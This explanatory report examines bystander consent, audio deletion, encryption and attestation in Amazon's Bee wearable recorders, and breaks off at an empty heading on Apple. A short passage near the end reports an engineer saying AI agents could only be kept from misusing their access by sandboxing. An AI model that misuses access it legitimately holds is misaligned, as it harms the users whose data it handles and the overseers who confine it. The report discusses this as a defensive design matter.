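# Privacy protections and bystander consent in Amazon's Bee Frontier and Bee Eclipse recorders

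## What are the Bee Frontier and Bee Eclipse, and whose speech do they capture?

The Bee Frontier and the Bee Eclipse, which Amazon announced on 15 October 2026, are small devices that pick up conversations. A customer wears the Frontier on the wrist or clips it to clothing, and the Eclipse attaches to the back of a phone. Software converts the speech to text, and a summary appears in an app. Amazon (2026) calls the products "personal AI" in its launch announcement, but this report uses the plainer word "recorder" because the announcement also describes "a recording" starting when the customer switches one on.

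Such a device raises two separate privacy questions. One is whether the user's data is safe from other people, including Amazon's own staff. The other is whether the people whose speech it contains agreed to be recorded. Even if Amazon fully secured the data, a transcript that only its owner could open might still contain the words of someone who never knew a microphone was on.

### The devices and the company behind them

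The Frontier costs $74.99 and went on sale the day it was announced. It is a silicone band with two microphones, a button that switches them on and off, and an indicator light that shows when the device is processing audio. Rao (2026) points out in *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option* that it has no display or health tracking. Amazon says the battery lasts up to seven days and that noise filtering lets the device work in a crowded restaurant or an open office.

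The Eclipse costs $99.99 and is about the size of a credit card. It attaches magnetically to a phone and runs for more than 21 days on a charge. It has the same single button and a similar light, but Amazon's description doesn't include the number of microphones. At launch Amazon said it would be available soon, but Rao reported that the company gave no date. It is unclear whether it has shipped since. Amazon's example of its use is a phone call in which family or friends plan a vacation, so the device can capture the speech of people who aren't in the same room.

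Both products descend from the Bee Pioneer, a $49.99 wristband made by a startup called Bee (officially Bluush Inc.). Android Authority tried an early version at the CES trade show in January 2025 and described a chatbot that could answer questions about its owner, and reminders generated from things the owner had said aloud. In July 2025 Bee's co-founder and chief executive, Maria de Lourdes Zollo, announced on LinkedIn that Amazon was buying the company. *Amazon buys wearable AI device maker Bee for an undisclosed sum* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) reported that the price was undisclosed and the deal had not yet closed. *Amazon goes shopping for an AI wearable* (Oreskovic, 2025) grouped the purchase with Amazon's earlier acquisitions of gadget startups, including the doorbell maker Ring.

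Bee joined Amazon later that year and kept adding to the Pioneer's software. In a post earlier in 2026, Amazon listed a feature that drafts emails and calendar invitations from what the user said, and another that looks for patterns across weeks of conversation, including "shifts in your relationships". The October launch brought the new hardware, a paid subscription, and connections to Amazon's shopping site and its assistant Alexa+.

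### Two friends in a café

Suppose Nora wears a Frontier and meets her friend Sam in a café, where two strangers at the next table are discussing medical test results that belong to one of them. Nora is the user, meaning the person who operates the device and holds the account. Sam is her conversation partner. The strangers are overheard persons, meaning people within range of the microphone who are not talking with the user. Sam and any stranger whose speech the device picks up are all bystanders, but Sam can see what is on Nora's wrist, and she can ask him whether he minds. She has no reason to speak to the strangers, and they have no particular reason to look at her.

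There is already some evidence that the device captures personal details about conversation partners. In *Bee Here Now*, Siegler (2026) describes using the $75 device for a few days. Siegler had set it up to recognise only the owner's voice, but the software still identified family members by name and eventually listed their "wants and needs", although nobody had entered their voices. It also summarised a conversation with a hotel bartender, and the summary became useful when the hotel charged for a drink that Siegler had not ordered. Siegler does not mention whether the bartender knew about the device. The article also says that Bee can make recordings as well as summaries, which conflicts with Amazon's statement that Bee devices never store audio, but it gives no example of a recording. This is one buyer's account, but a good summary of family conversations would probably include such details,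 because people call each other by name and talk about what they want.

It is harder to judge whether the recorders capture the strangers' speech, because Amazon gives no range for the microphones. Noise filtering may protect the strangers if the software treats their voices as background and drops them. But Amazon presents the filter as a way to get clean notes in a loud room, and nowhere describes it as a protection for people nearby. Bee similarly claimed that the Pioneer could understand its owner even on a busy construction site. A microphone that can follow Sam across a small table could probably also catch a clear voice from the next table, at least in fragments and when Nora and Sam are quiet.

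### From the button press to the to-do

Nora presses the button and the indicator light comes on. Amazon's software also reminds her to ask the others for permission. After that, she doesn't have to address the device or tell it which parts matter, as Bee says in the title of *Just speak naturally, no special commands needed*. The software therefore has to take in the whole conversation to find the useful parts.

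Suppose Sam recommends a novel, mentions that he is looking for a new flat, and asks Nora for her old landlord's number, which she promises to send. The audio goes through Bee Private Compute, Amazon's name for the protected servers that process Bee data. Software there transcribes the speech during the conversation, and Amazon says it then deletes the audio. An AI model writes a summary, which Nora can open in the app. If she pays for the subscription, she can also read the transcript, and she may find a suggested to-do reminding her to send Sam the number.

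If she connects other accounts, Bee can use the conversation to draft the email to Sam or put a dinner with him in her calendar. She can also ask Alexa+ for the name of a book a friend suggested. This is Amazon's own example, and the answer depends entirely on what the friend said. If she connects Bee to Amazon's shopping site, products she has mentioned can appear as recommendations on its homepage.

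A second press ends the capture. Bee's *Pioneer Hardware Interactions* explains that a double press on the Pioneer made the software process the conversation at once; Amazon's launch post does not mention this for the Frontier. In case she forgets to press, Nora can set the device to switch itself off after, say, 5 or 15 minutes in which it detects no sound. This works well in an empty living room but may not work at all in a café, which is rarely silent. If Nora stays to read after Sam leaves, talk at the next table could presumably keep the device running.

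Derived data remains in Nora's account. This is everything the software made from the audio and kept after the audio was gone, including the transcript, the summary, the to-dos and the facts that Bee remembers. Nora can correct or delete the summary and the remembered facts. Bee describes its product as learning the user's "patterns, preferences and relationships over time", so some of those facts may be about Sam, but the controls for editing them are in Nora's app.

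### What the free tier leaves out

Amazon sells the hardware once and the fuller software by subscription. Every new customer gets 30 days of Bee Pro, which then costs $11.99 a month or $99 a year. Those who do not subscribe fall back to the free tier, Bee Basic. The main differences, as Bee sets them out, are these:

| | Bee Basic | Bee Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Price after the first 30 days | Free | $11.99 a month or $99 a year |
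| Capture and conversation summaries | Yes | Yes |
| Storage | 14 days | Unlimited |
| Transcripts | No | Yes |
| Daily summaries and suggested to-dos | No | Yes |
| Insights and patterns | No | Yes |
| Desktop app and summary templates | No | Yes |
| Email, calendar, photo and health connections | No | Yes |
| Alexa and Amazon shopping | No | Yes |

Anyone who bought a Pioneer before 15 October 2026 keeps its existing features without paying. Seven paid months of Pro at the monthly rate cost a new Frontier owner more than the device.

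The choice of tier also affects Sam, who has no say in it. Both tiers capture the same conversation, but Basic gives Nora a summary for 14 days and no transcript. If the summary is wrong about what Sam said, neither of them can check his actual words. Siegler found the summaries very good but "maybe not 100% accurate". Pro includes the transcript, which makes errors easier to catch, and Nora can keep it in her account for as long as she wants.

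### Is Bee "always listening"?

Users can switch off a Bee device's microphone, so "always listening", a phrase journalists often use for these devices, is not literally true. Rao applies it to the Pioneer, and Shukla (2026), in *Amazon's New Gadgets Include An AI Assistant That's Always Listening To You*, applies it to the two new models. A light shows when the microphone is on, and the user can add a silence timer. Nora could carry a Frontier all week and turn it on for only one meeting.

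The phrase is close, though, to how Amazon hopes people will use the device. Amazon wrote of customers wearing Bee throughout the day while it builds a picture of their lives that "grows richer over time". According to the launch post, the Frontier's seven-day battery gives the device a full week without interruption, which lets it become "smarter and more useful". Bee advertised the Pioneer's "continuous presence" and let owners extend the silence timer from 5 minutes to as long as 24 hours. (Amazon has not said whether the Frontier allows the same range.) Water resistance also makes the Frontier easier to wear all day. Bee told Pioneer owners not to shower with the device on, whereas the Frontier has an IP67 rating, so it can survive a short time under water.

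The subscription also gives users a reason to record more often. Pro offers unlimited storage and a feature that finds patterns across months, and a user who records one meeting a week gets little from either. Shukla writes that Pro allows customers to "basically record your whole life". This is a loose description of what the extra money buys, since Bee stores text.

So it would be more accurate to say that Bee listens for as long as the user leaves it on, and that the product rewards the user for leaving it on. The distinction matters a good deal to Nora, who controls the button, but less to the strangers at the next table, who can't tell whether she switched the device on for Sam or has had it running since breakfast. It can pick up their words in either case.

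### Two consent rules and two promises

American laws on recording conversations vary by state, mainly between two kinds of rule. One-party consent allows recording if one participant agrees, and that can be the person recording. All-party consent allows it only if every participant agrees or, in some states, has been told. Nora's own consent could therefore be enough to record her conversation with Sam under the first rule, but under the second, Sam must also agree or, in some states, be told. Her consent would not cover the strangers' conversation under either rule, because she is not a participant in it.

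Amazon's public case for Bee rests mainly on two promises. The first is that audio is "processed in real time then deleted". The second is that, since Amazon bought Bee, only customers have had access to their transcripts and summaries, and "not even Amazon or Bee" can open them unless the customer chooses to share. That wording predates the new devices, but Rao reports the same assurance for the Frontier and the Eclipse.

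## What happens to the audio, and what is kept after it is deleted?

The audio of Sam's words goes to Amazon's servers, and a text version ends up in Nora's account. Amazon promises to delete the audio, but it has explained the later steps of that process better than the earlier ones.

### From the microphone to the server

The recorder depends on a phone, which connects to Amazon's servers. Pioneer owners pair the recorder and phone during set-up. In a conference talk, published with a transcript as AI Engineer's *Privacy-Preserving Intelligence for an Always-On Personal Agent* (2026), Bee engineer Steve Korshakov said the phone checks that the server is running approved software before sharing the key to the user's data. He said unencrypted data must stay on the protected servers, so Bee runs its own AI models there instead of passing the data to an outside AI company. Those models presumably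 include the one that turns speech into text, but Korshakov discussed private data in general and didn't describe how audio is handled.

Much less information is available about the steps before that. Speech recognition needs at least a moment of sound, so some part of the system has to hold a little audio in a buffer. Bee doesn't say on its current product page or in its Pioneer FAQ how long this buffer is, or whether it is on the recorder, the phone or the server.

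This matters most when a connection drops, such as when Nora leaves her phone in the car or she and Sam sit in a basement with no signal. Korshakov said that Bee doesn't require the phone to be online, but he was describing the assistant on the server, which can keep working on data it already has. New speech still has to reach the server.

Fieldy, a competing recorder, stores audio on the device when the phone isn't connected and transfers it later, which takes about five minutes per hour of audio. If Bee did the same, a recording of Sam's voice could stay on Nora's device for hours, and Amazon would find it hard to defend its promise that audio is "never stored". If Bee discards whatever it can't send, Amazon keeps that promise but Nora loses the record of the conversation. Transcribing speech on the device would avoid both problems, but in the Pioneer FAQ, Bee said it was still testing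 on-device AI and wasn't ready to release it broadly.

In *Bee Auto-Starts Recording after Reconnect (screen timeout)*, an owner who had linked a Bee device by Bluetooth to Omi, another company's app, complained that recording restarted whenever the phone reconnected, without a button press. The fault may lie with Omi, so this is weak evidence about Bee's own app. But if the device can send audio to software that Amazon doesn't run, Amazon's promise to delete audio doesn't ensure that the other software deletes it.

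### What the deletion promise commits Amazon to

Amazon and Bee have worded the promise in several ways, which are not equivalent:

| Wording | Where it appears | What it commits Amazon to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "processed in real time then deleted" | Amazon's launch announcement | Working on audio as it arrives, and deleting it afterwards | How soon afterwards |
| "processed instantly and then deleted" | Bee's product page | Much the same | How soon afterwards |
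| "Immediately deleted after processing" | Bee's Pioneer FAQ | Deleting audio as soon as processing ends | When processing ends |
| "never stored" | Amazon's launch announcement; the FAQ has "Never saved or stored" | Keeping no lasting copy | Whether a brief copy counts |

How long the audio lasts depends on what "processing" means. Bee's software transcribes speech during the conversation and also has to write a summary. Bee has also used the word for a whole conversation, saying that a double press on the Pioneer would "process or bookmark a conversation". The audio may last only seconds if processing ends with the transcript, but if it ends with the summary, the audio could last as long as the conversation, which might be hours on a device left running in a café. Keeping it that long could help the software tell speakers apart, which it can usually do better with more of each voice to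 compare. The phrase "in real time" suggests the shorter period, but doesn't set a limit.

"Never stored" is the strongest wording and, taken literally, conflicts with the others, because Amazon can't delete audio it never held. The phrase probably means the audio passes through a computer's working memory without reaching a disk or database. AI Engineer's write-up of Korshakov's talk uses the more careful phrase "without permanent storage of the original audio". At launch Amazon applied "never stored" to "all Bee devices", so the promise covers the Frontier and the Eclipse as well as the Pioneer.

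These statements all come from marketing and help material. The privacy notice at Bee's web address is Amazon's general *Privacy Notice* (2026), which has no clause on audio from Bee devices and sets no deadline for deleting it.

Bee advertises regular third-party security audits. Korshakov said that Bee works with prominent audit firms and can show them any version of the software it has ever deployed. An auditor with that access could find out whether the software writes audio to disk. But Bee doesn't release the full audit material, so outsiders can't tell whether any auditor tested deletion. Bee also keeps a public log of the software approved to run on its servers. The log helps establish which program is running, but someone would still have to examine the program to learn what it does with the audio.

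The deletion promise is therefore plausible but has not been publicly verified. Siegler's passing remark that Bee can also make recordings is weak evidence against it.

### What stays in Nora's account

For free users, the 14-day storage limit applies to the text that remains. Bee's comparison of the two tiers doesn't specify whether the software erases an item on day 15 or only hides it. It is also unclear whether the limit applies to the facts Bee stores about people or only to the summaries.

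New customers get a 30-day free trial of Pro, so someone who uses the device daily and then doesn't subscribe will have about 16 days of material that is older than the free tier allows. Users can also delete transcripts and summaries at any time, and Bee told Pioneer owners that deletions were permanent and immediate.

Bee probably makes transcripts even for free-tier users, who can't read them. Some AI models can summarise sound directly, but Bee already produces transcripts for its Pro subscribers, and a separate method for free users would be extra work. It is less clear whether Bee discards each transcript once the summary exists or keeps it for the 14 days so that a customer who upgrades can read it. The comparison table is consistent with both. A customer could test this after the trial by using Basic for a week, subscribing, and checking whether that week's transcripts appear.

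If Bee holds the transcripts, Sam's exact words are on a server even though neither he nor Nora can read them. Nora could presumably delete the whole conversation, but she couldn't first check the text for anything he would want removed.

Bee may also keep a voiceprint, a measurement of the voice that can identify the speaker. Owners train the software to recognise them during set-up, and it has to keep their voiceprint to go on recognising them. BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare* reported that Bee's earlier privacy notice listed voice patterns among the data it could collect. Whether Bee keeps voiceprints of anyone besides the owner is unclear. When it named Siegler's relatives, it may have picked up their names from the conversation. A stored voiceprint would make it easier to recognise Sam as the same man in March and in June, and deleting the audio would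 not delete the voiceprint.

### Ten million tokens a year

Korshakov estimated that one person usually captures about ten million tokens a year. Tokens are the units of text that language models process, and each averages roughly three-quarters of a word in English. Ten million tokens is therefore about 7.5 million words a year, or 20,500 a day. At 150 words a minute, that is about 137 minutes of speech a day.

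The estimate is rough. Korshakov didn't explain how he arrived at it, and his slide on "a year of human signals" showed an envelope beside the microphone, so some of the tokens may come from email. The estimate is still plausible for someone who wears the device through a working day, but it is far too high for someone who only records a weekly meeting.

Other people speak many of those words. Bee advertises software that handles "both sides of every call", and in an ordinary two-person conversation the other person might do half of the talking. If so, a typical account would gain about 10,000 words a day from bystanders, or more than 3.5 million a year. A year's text from both speakers would cover more than 800 hours of speech but take up only around 45 megabytes, less than many phone apps, so storage costs give Bee little reason to delete it.

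At Korshakov's rate, the free tier's 14 days would cover about 287,000 words of conversation, roughly the length of three novels, although a free user sees only summaries. Korshakov also said that people usually tell friends and family extremely sensitive things within the first week of recording, enough to learn "virtually everything about the person". If he is right, the 14-day limit prevents a long history from building up but does little to limit how revealing the account is at any one time.

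### What deletion prevents

Once the audio is deleted, nobody can replay Sam's voice, train software to imitate it, or run a future program over it to judge his mood, his health or where he grew up. A thief who broke into Nora's account could read that Sam is looking for a flat, but wouldn't have a sample of his voice to use in faking a phone call to his bank.

Deleting the audio also means that words missing from the transcript can't be recovered later. Suppose the noise filter treated the strangers' talk about test results as background, and none of it reached the transcript. If Amazon kept the audio, better software might recover their words in a few years. For overheard people, this may be the most useful part of the promise to delete audio, though it doesn't protect words that the software did transcribe.

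Deleting the audio protects people who mainly fear a copy of their voice being kept, but it does very little for those who fear a record of what they said, because the words that reached the transcript remain. Nora can search them and quote them to someone else. Bee can combine them with months of other conversations to infer what Sam wants, whom he is close to and how his friendship with Nora is changing. Text is easier to use for these purposes than audio, which someone would first have to listen to or transcribe. Whether the missing audio changes Nora's legal position depends on the state she is in.

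In the Pioneer FAQ, Bee described a setting that would address the second fear more directly. Users could name topics that the software should never process and places where it should pause by itself. If Nora ruled out health, for example, the test results might never become text. But Nora would choose the topics, and the feature was only a plan at the time.

### Errors that nobody can check

Deleting the audio removes the best evidence of what people actually said. Suppose the transcript has Sam promising to send the landlord's number, when Nora promised it. The line looks just like a correct one, and Sam may never find out about the mistake. Nora can fix it if she remembers the conversation, but she bought the device partly so that she wouldn't have to remember.

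The Pioneer made errors of this kind in 2025, when Victoria Song wore one for a month and reviewed it for The Verge. Al-Sibai reports in *New AI Gadget Records Your Entire Life and Then Lies to You* that the software had trouble telling Song apart from other people in the conversation, television characters and a Kendrick Lamar song. After one bus ride, it concluded that Song, a journalist in New York, had a patient in Louisiana who was going to harm someone, and it later suggested following up with the patient.

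Another passenger may have been talking about a patient, and the software attributed the words to Song. If so, a stranger's confidential remark ended up in Song's account as a fact about Song. The software may also have misheard something harmless or made the story up, and a recording would have shown which explanation was right.

To catch mistakes, the Pioneer's app prompted the owner at 8 pm each day to confirm or deny its inferences, many of which were wrong. This works reasonably well for facts about the owner, who knows whether she has a patient in Louisiana. It works less well for facts about Sam, which Nora may not know, and the app doesn't prompt him. Zollo, Bee's chief executive, told The Verge that the company was working on "liveness detection" to stop the device from mistaking broadcasts for real conversations. That would address speech from the television, but not from the passenger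 on the bus.

Song also tried muting the Pioneer around other people to protect their privacy, but details from those conversations still seemed to appear in the daily summaries. The mute may have failed, Song may have been wrong about when the device was muted, or someone may have repeated the details later while the microphone was working. Without the audio, it is hard to tell which explanation is right. A failed mute would be serious, because muting is the obvious thing to do when someone objects to being recorded.

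This was one reviewer's experience, and Bee has had more than a year since then to improve the software. It shows which errors the Pioneer could make, but not how often the Frontier makes them. Siegler had a much better experience with the newer $75 device and judged its summaries "close enough for the purposes of aiding recall", but did not count the errors or compare the summaries with a recording.

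A summary can help someone remember without being very reliable, but people may use the summaries for more than that. In the dispute over the hotel drink, the summary matched Siegler's memory. Siegler thought that such a summary could probably be manipulated, and doubted that it would stand up in court in some states. A hotel would also have good reason to be wary, since a Bee user can edit a summary and there is no recording to compare it with.

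Amazon could make errors easier to correct by keeping the audio for, say, an hour so that users could replay the conversation. Nora could then check who had promised to send the number. But for that hour she would have a recording of Sam's voice, and possibly of the strangers at the next table.

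## How does the encryption keep Amazon from reading transcripts?

Amazon also promises that nobody at the company can read the text that remains. It encrypts the stored text, and Nora's phone holds the only permanent copy of the key. But the phone temporarily sends the key to Amazon's servers, which need it to summarise her conversations. The promise therefore depends on who can change the software on those servers, and on how well the hardware prevents the people who run the servers from reading what is in memory.

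Rao reports that both the Frontier and the Eclipse use this arrangement, called Bee Private Compute. Most of the public detail comes from *Privacy-Preserving Intelligence* (Korshakov, 2026), a conference talk that Bee's engineer gave about eight months after Amazon acquired Bee.

### Four kinds of protection

Companies use the word "encrypted" for several arrangements, and only some of them keep the company itself out.

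| Protection | What it does | Who can still read the text |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption in transit | Scrambles data between the phone and the server | The company that runs the server |
| Encryption at rest | Scrambles data on the server's disks | Whoever holds the disk key, usually the company |
| End-to-end encryption | Scrambles data on one user's device and unscrambles it only on that user's or a recipient's device | The users |
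| Confidential computing | Unscrambles data on the server, in memory that the hardware isolates | The software inside the isolated memory |

BGR reported that Bee claims to encrypt data in transit and at rest, which is standard. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes confidential computing as protecting data at the remaining stage, when a computer has to decrypt the data to use it.

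Bee uses confidential computing, in which its servers read the text but can't decrypt anything until the customer's phone gives them the key. Bee advertises this as "encryption that only you control", which is fair if "control" means deciding when to supply the key. But a customer could easily take the slogan to mean end-to-end encryption and wrongly conclude that the key never leaves their phone.

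The "you" in the slogan is also Nora alone. Sam has no key, even to his own words.

Amazon says it encrypts transcripts, summaries and to-dos. Korshakov claimed more broadly that Bee encrypts everything and offers no way to turn the encryption off. But Amazon still has to know who Nora is to bill her, and it would normally be able to see when her phone connects to its servers and how much data it sends. That information could suggest that she had a three-hour conversation on Tuesday evening, without revealing what was said.

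### Why the server needs readable text

An encrypted transcript looks like random characters, so neither a person nor a language model could find Nora's promise to send the landlord's number in it. Some machine has to decrypt the text first. 1Password, a password manager, had the same problem and also turned to confidential computing. It considers end-to-end encryption the strongest defence for customers' data but acknowledges that this encryption "limits what's possible" when a new feature needs a server to process that data.

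Bee could avoid the problem by running its models on the phone. Korshakov objected that a personal assistant should work continuously, sometimes for days on one task, without draining the customer's battery. He compared it to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which had progressed from small requests to jobs lasting hours. His argument is stronger for an assistant that acts on its own than for one that only summarizes conversations. A model on a recent phone might manage the summaries, though perhaps not as well as a large model on a server.

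There is also a mathematical way to compute on data without decrypting it. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, explains on its security blog that the machine doing the work doesn't have the key, so a person with full access to that machine learns nothing. This method would suit Amazon's promise well, but it is slow. Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential computing and so has a reason to play down the alternative, says that the most general version, fully homomorphic encryption, doesn't scale to complex workloads and that running a real-world database with it is virtually impossible. Still, using a large language model to summarise hours of conversation takes a lot of computation, so it isn't surprising that Bee chose to decrypt the text on a server.

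### How the phone lends out the key

The key starts on Nora's phone, and Korshakov said that Bee doesn't store it permanently anywhere else. He didn't explain how a customer who loses her phone gets her history back. Bee must have some way to restore it, since Pro subscribers pay for unlimited storage. A backup through the phone's operating system could keep the key from Amazon, but a recovery copy that Amazon could open would defeat the purpose of the encryption.

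Before the phone lends the key, it uses attestation to check what software the server is running. As the server starts, its hardware calculates a short string of characters from the software, called a measurement, which changes if anyone alters even one line of the program. The hardware signs this measurement with its own secret key, so altered software can't simply report the old measurement. Edgeless compares the resulting certificate to the ones websites use to prove their identity.

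The phone also checks that the software appears in a transparency log. For this, Bee uses Sigstore, an open-source system for publicly recording signed software. Tinfoil (2025), a company that offers similar protected servers, says the last step of its own check compares the server's measurement with the one in the Sigstore entry. If they don't match, the customer's software won't use the server. Bee's check probably works in much the same way, but Korshakov said the full method was too complicated for his talk.

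Suppose someone at Amazon built a version of the server software that copied Nora's key to a file, and ran it only for her. The hardware would measure that version accurately, but the measurement is of little use if her phone has no list of approved software to check it against. With the log, her phone would refuse that version unless Amazon had entered it in the public log, where the entry would stay for others to find. This protection works only if somebody reads the log and can recognise an entry that doesn't belong.

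If the checks succeed, the phone sends the key to Bee's main server, which copies it to selected similar machines inside the protected system. Korshakov didn't say how many. The copies presumably let the assistant keep working if one machine fails while Nora's phone is off. Each copy also adds a machine whose memory has to stay private.

Every copy of the key on Amazon's servers expires after seven days. Korshakov said that a 24-hour limit would be too short because a customer might not open her phone for a day, and the assistant would miss something. This suggests that the phone renews the servers' copy whenever it reconnects. If so, Amazon's servers have a usable key all year for a customer who opens the app every morning, and the limit hardly affects her. The limit matters more if she stops using the recorder and the app. After a week, the servers should have no key left, and any text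 still on Amazon's disks should be unreadable until her phone reconnects.

The AI models run inside the same protected system, on machines that don't receive the key. As AI Engineer notes in its write-up of the talk, keeping a key off a machine doesn't keep all readable data off it. To summarise the café conversation, a model has to receive it in readable form. But an intruder on that machine would see only the material passing through it, and couldn't unlock the rest of Nora's history. Withholding the key from these machines is sensible because Bee runs many models and several kinds of software for serving them, which gives an intruder more to attack.

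Large models also tend to run on graphics processors or other specialised chips, which need their own protection to keep the operator out. Korshakov didn't say which chips Bee uses for this or how it isolates them.

### Guarding against Amazon's own engineers

The easiest way to steal keys from this system would be to change the software that receives them. Bee's engineers write that software, so they are the obvious people to guard against. Korshakov said the aim was to ensure that nobody inside Amazon could release a change unnoticed.

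Amazon gave control of the log and its signing keys to a separate team, or possibly more than one. Bee builds the matching verification keys into its phone apps and servers, which should reject software that the other team hasn't signed. Korshakov called these the team's signing keys, but normally only the public half of a key pair goes into an app. He said that Bee's engineers can't control that team and that very senior employees have to approve any change. He considered an unauthorised release "virtually impossible" at a company of Amazon's size.

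The approval process is slow, so Bee splits each release in two. It first prepares a base image, which contains the tools that measure everything loaded afterwards. To deploy a version, it combines that image with a manifest, a file listing what the machine will run, and records the manifest in the log. Korshakov didn't make clear whether each manifest needs the same senior approval as the base image. If it does, the split would seem to save little time. If it doesn't, Bee's engineers may have more freedom to change the everyday software than his description of the approvals suggests, although every change would still appear in the public log.

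The separation is probably quite effective against one dishonest or curious engineer, who would have to persuade colleagues in another part of the company to sign a malicious program, and a record of it would remain. It is much less effective against a decision by Amazon's leadership, since both teams work for Amazon. A court order might have the same effect as such a decision, depending on what the law could require Amazon to build.

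In 2026, Amazon's Ring business introduced Throw Away the Key Encryption, a feature meant to reduce the amount of customers' video available to the company and so to the police. In *Cold TAKE*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) thought the feature might add a "speed bump" but fell well short of the privacy that people should demand from home cameras. Ring's system is different from Bee's, so their verdict doesn't settle anything about Bee, but it shows that the claim "Amazon can't see it" needs checking for each product.

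### Why joining Amazon made this harder

Bee ran on Amazon's cloud before Amazon bought the startup. As an ordinary customer, Bee could rely on a barrier between itself and the cloud company. AWS says that its Nitro System, the hardware and software underneath its rented servers, gives AWS operators no way to get into a customer's server. That barrier doesn't restrict the customer's own staff, and AWS offers separate tools for that.

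After Amazon acquired Bee, a promise that AWS can't see inside Bee's servers no longer meant that Amazon couldn't, because Bee's engineers were now Amazon employees. Korshakov said that this forced Bee to protect the data from internal threats too, and that the configuration had been easier before. Amazon's promise about transcripts starts from the acquisition, which suggests that some Bee staff could technically have opened them before then, although neither Amazon nor Korshakov says so explicitly.

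The change of owner put the service under a much larger company that has far more data about Nora, but it also seems to have given her a technical barrier that the startup didn't provide.

### What Nora still has to trust

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) identifies the need for user trust as a fundamental challenge in confidential computing. Attestation can show a phone which firmware and software the server depends on, but a customer like Nora still has to decide whether to trust them, and she can't inspect them herself.

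Nora has to trust the phone app first. It holds the key, displays the readable text, and decides whether a server has passed the check. Amazon writes the app, and a malicious update could send the key elsewhere or accept a different team's signature. The server checks wouldn't prevent this. Korshakov described a log of the software on Bee's servers but didn't say whether it also covers the app. Nora has some protection because app stores generally send the same version to many customers, and security researchers can examine it. An attack on her alone would be easier to hide if the app contained an inactive feature that Amazon's servers could switch on for one account.

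Nora also has to trust the approved server code. Attestation confirms which program a server is running, but a program with a serious mistake can still pass. Suppose a developer adds a line that helps diagnose crashes by writing recent text to an ordinary log file, and the reviewers miss it. The other team signs the release, the public log records it, and Nora's phone correctly confirms that the server is running the approved version. Parts of her conversations then collect in a file that Amazon's staff can open.

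Korshakov accepted that Bee's software has bugs. To limit them, Bee wrote only about 20,000 lines of custom code, in a memory-safe language, which rules out a common class of memory errors. Most of that code verifies attestation. For nearly everything else, Bee reuses popular existing software. Korshakov previously worked at Telegram, which built its own cryptography, a choice he now considers questionable.

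A good team can properly audit twenty thousand lines of code, but the operating system and the software that runs the models also handle Nora's data inside the protected system, and they are probably far larger. More people have looked for faults in widely used software, but Bee still has to install the fixes promptly, and each fix has to pass through the release process.

The approved software also includes an AI agent, whose behaviour depends partly on the text it reads. AI Engineer's write-up points out that encryption doesn't stop an agent from misusing access that it legitimately has. Korshakov said Bee had tried several ways to make agents behave, but only sandboxing worked, which means confining an agent to an environment where harmful actions aren't available. He would also put an intermediary between the agent and anything outside the sandbox that it tries to change, but he didn't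 describe how the intermediary would approve requests. Attestation can confirm that the sandbox software is the approved version, but someone still has to test whether it confines the agent.

### Attacks on the hardware

This protection depends on hardware that measures software accurately and keeps its memory private. The *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, an AI company that offers such a service, names two risks that the technology doesn't fully eliminate. In a side-channel attack, the attacker works out secrets from indirect signs, such as how long a calculation takes. A physical attack requires access to the machine itself.

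In 2025, researchers demonstrated physical attacks called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. They defeated protections built into Intel and AMD processors by placing a small circuit, made from parts costing about $50 to $1,000, between a server's processor and its memory chips. In some cases they extracted the secret keys that processors use for attestation. Intel and AMD said their products weren't designed to withstand this kind of physical access. In January 2026, another group described StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that someone controlling the host machine could exploit through software alone. AMD issued fixes.

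Stealing an attestation key could be worse than reading one server's memory. The thief could set up an unprotected machine and sign a statement that it was running Bee's approved software. A phone that accepted the statement would send the machine its key, and the public log would show nothing unusual because the forged measurement would match a genuine entry.

Most businesses that rent cloud servers can reasonably set physical attacks aside because they trust the cloud company to guard its buildings. That reasoning doesn't work for Bee, because Amazon guards the buildings and is also the company that customers have been told can't read their data. An engineer on the Bee team probably can't walk into a data centre and open a server, but Amazon as a whole certainly can.

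Whether these attacks would work on Bee depends on its hardware. Korshakov said only that Bee uses "normal EC2 instances", the servers that AWS rents to everyone. AWS offers several kinds of protection on these servers, including AMD's SEV-SNP, which was one of the targets of the 2025 and 2026 research. If Bee relies on SEV-SNP, the findings are relevant, although a given attack may not work on every processor model or after an update.

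AWS also offers attestation through NitroTPM, a component of its own Nitro System. The published attacks on Intel's and AMD's attestation keys wouldn't automatically apply to it. But if Bee used NitroTPM, Amazon would make the hardware, operate it, and write the software, and Nora's phone would rely on an Amazon component to confirm that Amazon can't see her data. Tinfoil lists the hardware manufacturer among the parties its own customers still have to trust, and for a Bee customer that manufacturer may be Amazon.

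No public evidence shows that anyone has used such an attack against Bee. An outside criminal who wanted to read about Sam's flat would find it much easier to steal Nora's unlocked phone. The research is more relevant to how literally to take the word "can't" in Amazon's promise.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can look at Bee's entries in the Sigstore log. Korshakov invited people to do so and said they could verify that the server software was genuine. An outsider might learn from the log that Bee released a new version on a certain day, and could notice an unexpected release. But to learn what the software does, a researcher needs the program itself, preferably with its source code, and Bee shows that only to its auditors.

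Bee also hadn't published its attestation method at the time of the talk, though Korshakov said it would "at some point". Without it, independent developers can't easily build their own checker, and customers have to rely on the one in Amazon's app.

Bee's certificates are harder to find than those of ordinary websites. Each Bee server receives a certificate containing its attestation documents and the proof of its log entry. Bee issues these through a private authority because, Korshakov said, public certificates would fill up the public logs that record them. That is a reasonable engineering choice, but it prevents outsiders from using those logs to look for Bee's servers. Korshakov also mentioned a possible proxy that would accept ordinary web connections with a "lighter" form of attestation. Bee hadn't built it, and it would be worth knowing which checks the lighter form leaves out.

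Amazon appears to have started explaining more. By early October 2026, it was promoting an article on how Bee Private Compute protects data. It is unclear whether the article includes the attestation method, and there is no sign that Amazon has released the audit reports.

For now, an outsider can confirm that Bee keeps a public record of its server software, but has to take Amazon's word for most of what that software does. Korshakov's account is detailed and technically plausible, and he volunteered several limits, but he is not an independent source because he helped build the system.

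### How Apple does it

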